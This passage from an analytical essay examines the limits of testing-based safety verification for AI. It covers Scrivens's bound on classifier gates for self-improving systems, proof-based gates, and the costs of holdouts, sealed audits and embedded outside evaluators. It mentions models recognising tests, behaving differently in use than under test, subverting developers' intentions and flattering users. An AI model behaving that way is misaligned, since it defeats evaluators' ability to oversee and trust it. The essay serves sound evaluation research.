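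Developers of the most advanced models do not usually make numerical claims of this kind. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A verbal rating can reflect incidents, expert judgement and internal evidence that do not fit the formula, but it gives no rate to compare with a bound. OpenAI also wrote in its change log for GPT-6 Astra that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

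### Whether a gate can limit risk and keep accepting updates

The calculation so far concerns one final system. A system that keeps improving itself needs a new decision for every change, and Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that testing cannot support these decisions indefinitely. In round n, the system proposes a change to its own parameters. A gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the *true positive rate*. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting improvements.

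The argument applies to a *classifier gate*, which decides from measured features of a change.

1. Assume that safe and unsafe changes overlap on these features, so that any range of measurements that a safe change can produce can also come from an unsafe one.
2. A strict gate then has to reject most safe changes too. For each round, TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where β is less than 1 and C depends on how different the two groups look.
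3. Let δₙ shrink like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1, which keeps the total risk finite. Under a condition on how much the two groups differ, the sum of the true positive rates is then finite as well.

Scrivens also calculates a limit for any finite run. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ add up to 1 over a million rounds. The best possible classifier gate accepts about 87 safe changes if every round offers one. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000, or half of all safe changes, for a gate that uses formal proofs.

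The proof-based gate starts from a controller that is known to avoid every obstacle by at least a margin m in a fixed list of situations. Changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves its path by at most Ld, where L is a *Lipschitz constant*. If the new parameters are within m/L of the original ones, the path moves by less than m and cannot reach an obstacle. The gate accepts every change inside this radius and never accepts one that is unsafe in the listed situations.

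**The overlap assumption does not hold for every feature.** The proof-based gate is a yes/no rule that depends on a measured feature, the distance from the original parameters. Every change within the radius is safe, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. The bound constrains only rules that use features on which the two overlap, although Scrivens writes that it "constrains any binary decision rule". The useful distinction is therefore between features with a proven safe region and features without one.

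**The evidence in each round has a fixed strength.** The separation between safe and unsafe changes grows with the square root of the number of examples the gate tests. In Scrivens's example, about 23 times as many test examples per round would raise the separation from 1 to 4.75 standard deviations. The classifier gate could then also accept half of the safe changes, or 500,000 in a million rounds, at the same total risk. The number of examples needed per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This works if the gate uses fresh data or accounts for reuse, and if unsafe changes are worse than safe ones by some minimum amount, since barely unsafe changes remain hard to detect.

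The theorem does not cover every way of allocating the risk. Scrivens acknowledges that if δₙ shrinks like 1/(n·ln²n), the total risk is finite but the best classifier gate may keep accepting improvements for ever. The limit for finite runs still applies, so this exception matters little in practice when the strength of the evidence is fixed.

Every change the proof-based gate accepts keeps the controller within a fixed distance of the original, so its path can never move by more than m in the listed situations. The gate could therefore accept infinitely many changes and improve the controller by only a limited amount. Moving beyond this region takes a new proof from a new starting point, and Scrivens refers to a companion paper for experiments that link several such regions.

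The evidence for language models is much weaker than for the controller. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's *perplexity* on a holdout, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value. This criterion measures text quality, not safety. Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from random probes, with a fivefold allowance. The formula m/L gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the trained parameters. All 50 random changes inside the radius met the criterion. By the calculation for clean records, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such changes would fail it.

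Scrivens also derived a Lipschitz constant from the structure of such models, without probes. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the resulting radius allows about two small training steps before the developer needs a new proof. The remaining argument is that a classifier gate with a fixed amount of evidence per round and a fixed total risk accepts fewer and fewer changes, which agrees with the rising threshold in REUSE.

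### What fresh holdouts, sealed audits and proofs cost

A developer who cannot get a useful bound from a reused holdout can instead use a fresh holdout for each system, a *sealed audit*, or a formal proof for a limited set of situations. In a sealed audit, an outside body keeps trials that the developer never sees and returns a single verdict. The table compares what each alternative requires for a one-in-a-million claim at 95% confidence.

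| Method | Cost | What the developer may learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holdout with 20 free yes/no answers | 17 million clean trials | 20 yes/no answers | Changed conditions, unscored harms, test recognition |
| A fresh holdout for each of 20 systems | Up to 120 million trials in total | Everything, after each test | The same |
| A sealed audit | 3 million clean trials, plus the auditors' work | One verdict | The same, though auditors can look for new harms |
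| A proof for a limited domain | The proof, and a new one after larger changes | Everything | Situations outside the domain and harms outside the definition |

Fresh holdouts for 20 tests take 120 million trials in total, because each test gets only a twentieth of the permitted error and therefore needs 6 million. A reused holdout with yes/no answers needs 17 million. If people had to check the trials at two seconds each, the rate that Renggli and colleagues assume for simple labels, the fresh holdouts would take about 67,000 hours and the reused one about 9,400. With fresh holdouts, however, the developers can study every failure after each test, which they cannot do when feedback is restricted. Fresh holdouts therefore suit a team that needs to understand its failures, while a reused holdout suits one that only needs a decision.

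A sealed audit needs the fewest trials, because the developers learn nothing from the holdout before the verdict. If the verdict is a bare "fail", the auditors can reuse the trials for a second attempt, and the requirement rises only to 3.7 million. It rises much faster if the auditors explain the failure. An auditor without the developer's data also has a less representative holdout. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

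Current outside assessments are not sealed in this sense. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Its assessors receive unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

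Assessors and researchers learn from each other when they talk, so such an audit cannot have the N = 1 of a single planned test unless the assessors keep one set of trials entirely to themselves. But Apollo plans to examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt to do so. Both questions bear directly on whether a model behaves in use as it does under test, and a sealed set of trials with a single verdict could not answer either.

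A proof does not need random trials, so it avoids the problems of reuse and rare failures. It also holds whether or not the system recognises a test, because it covers every situation within its domain. But the domain can be very small. Scrivens's controller proof covers a finite list of start and target points, and gives no guarantee for a controller that starts anywhere else. A proof also depends on a correct definition of harm, which is feasible for hitting an obstacle and much harder for flattering a user.
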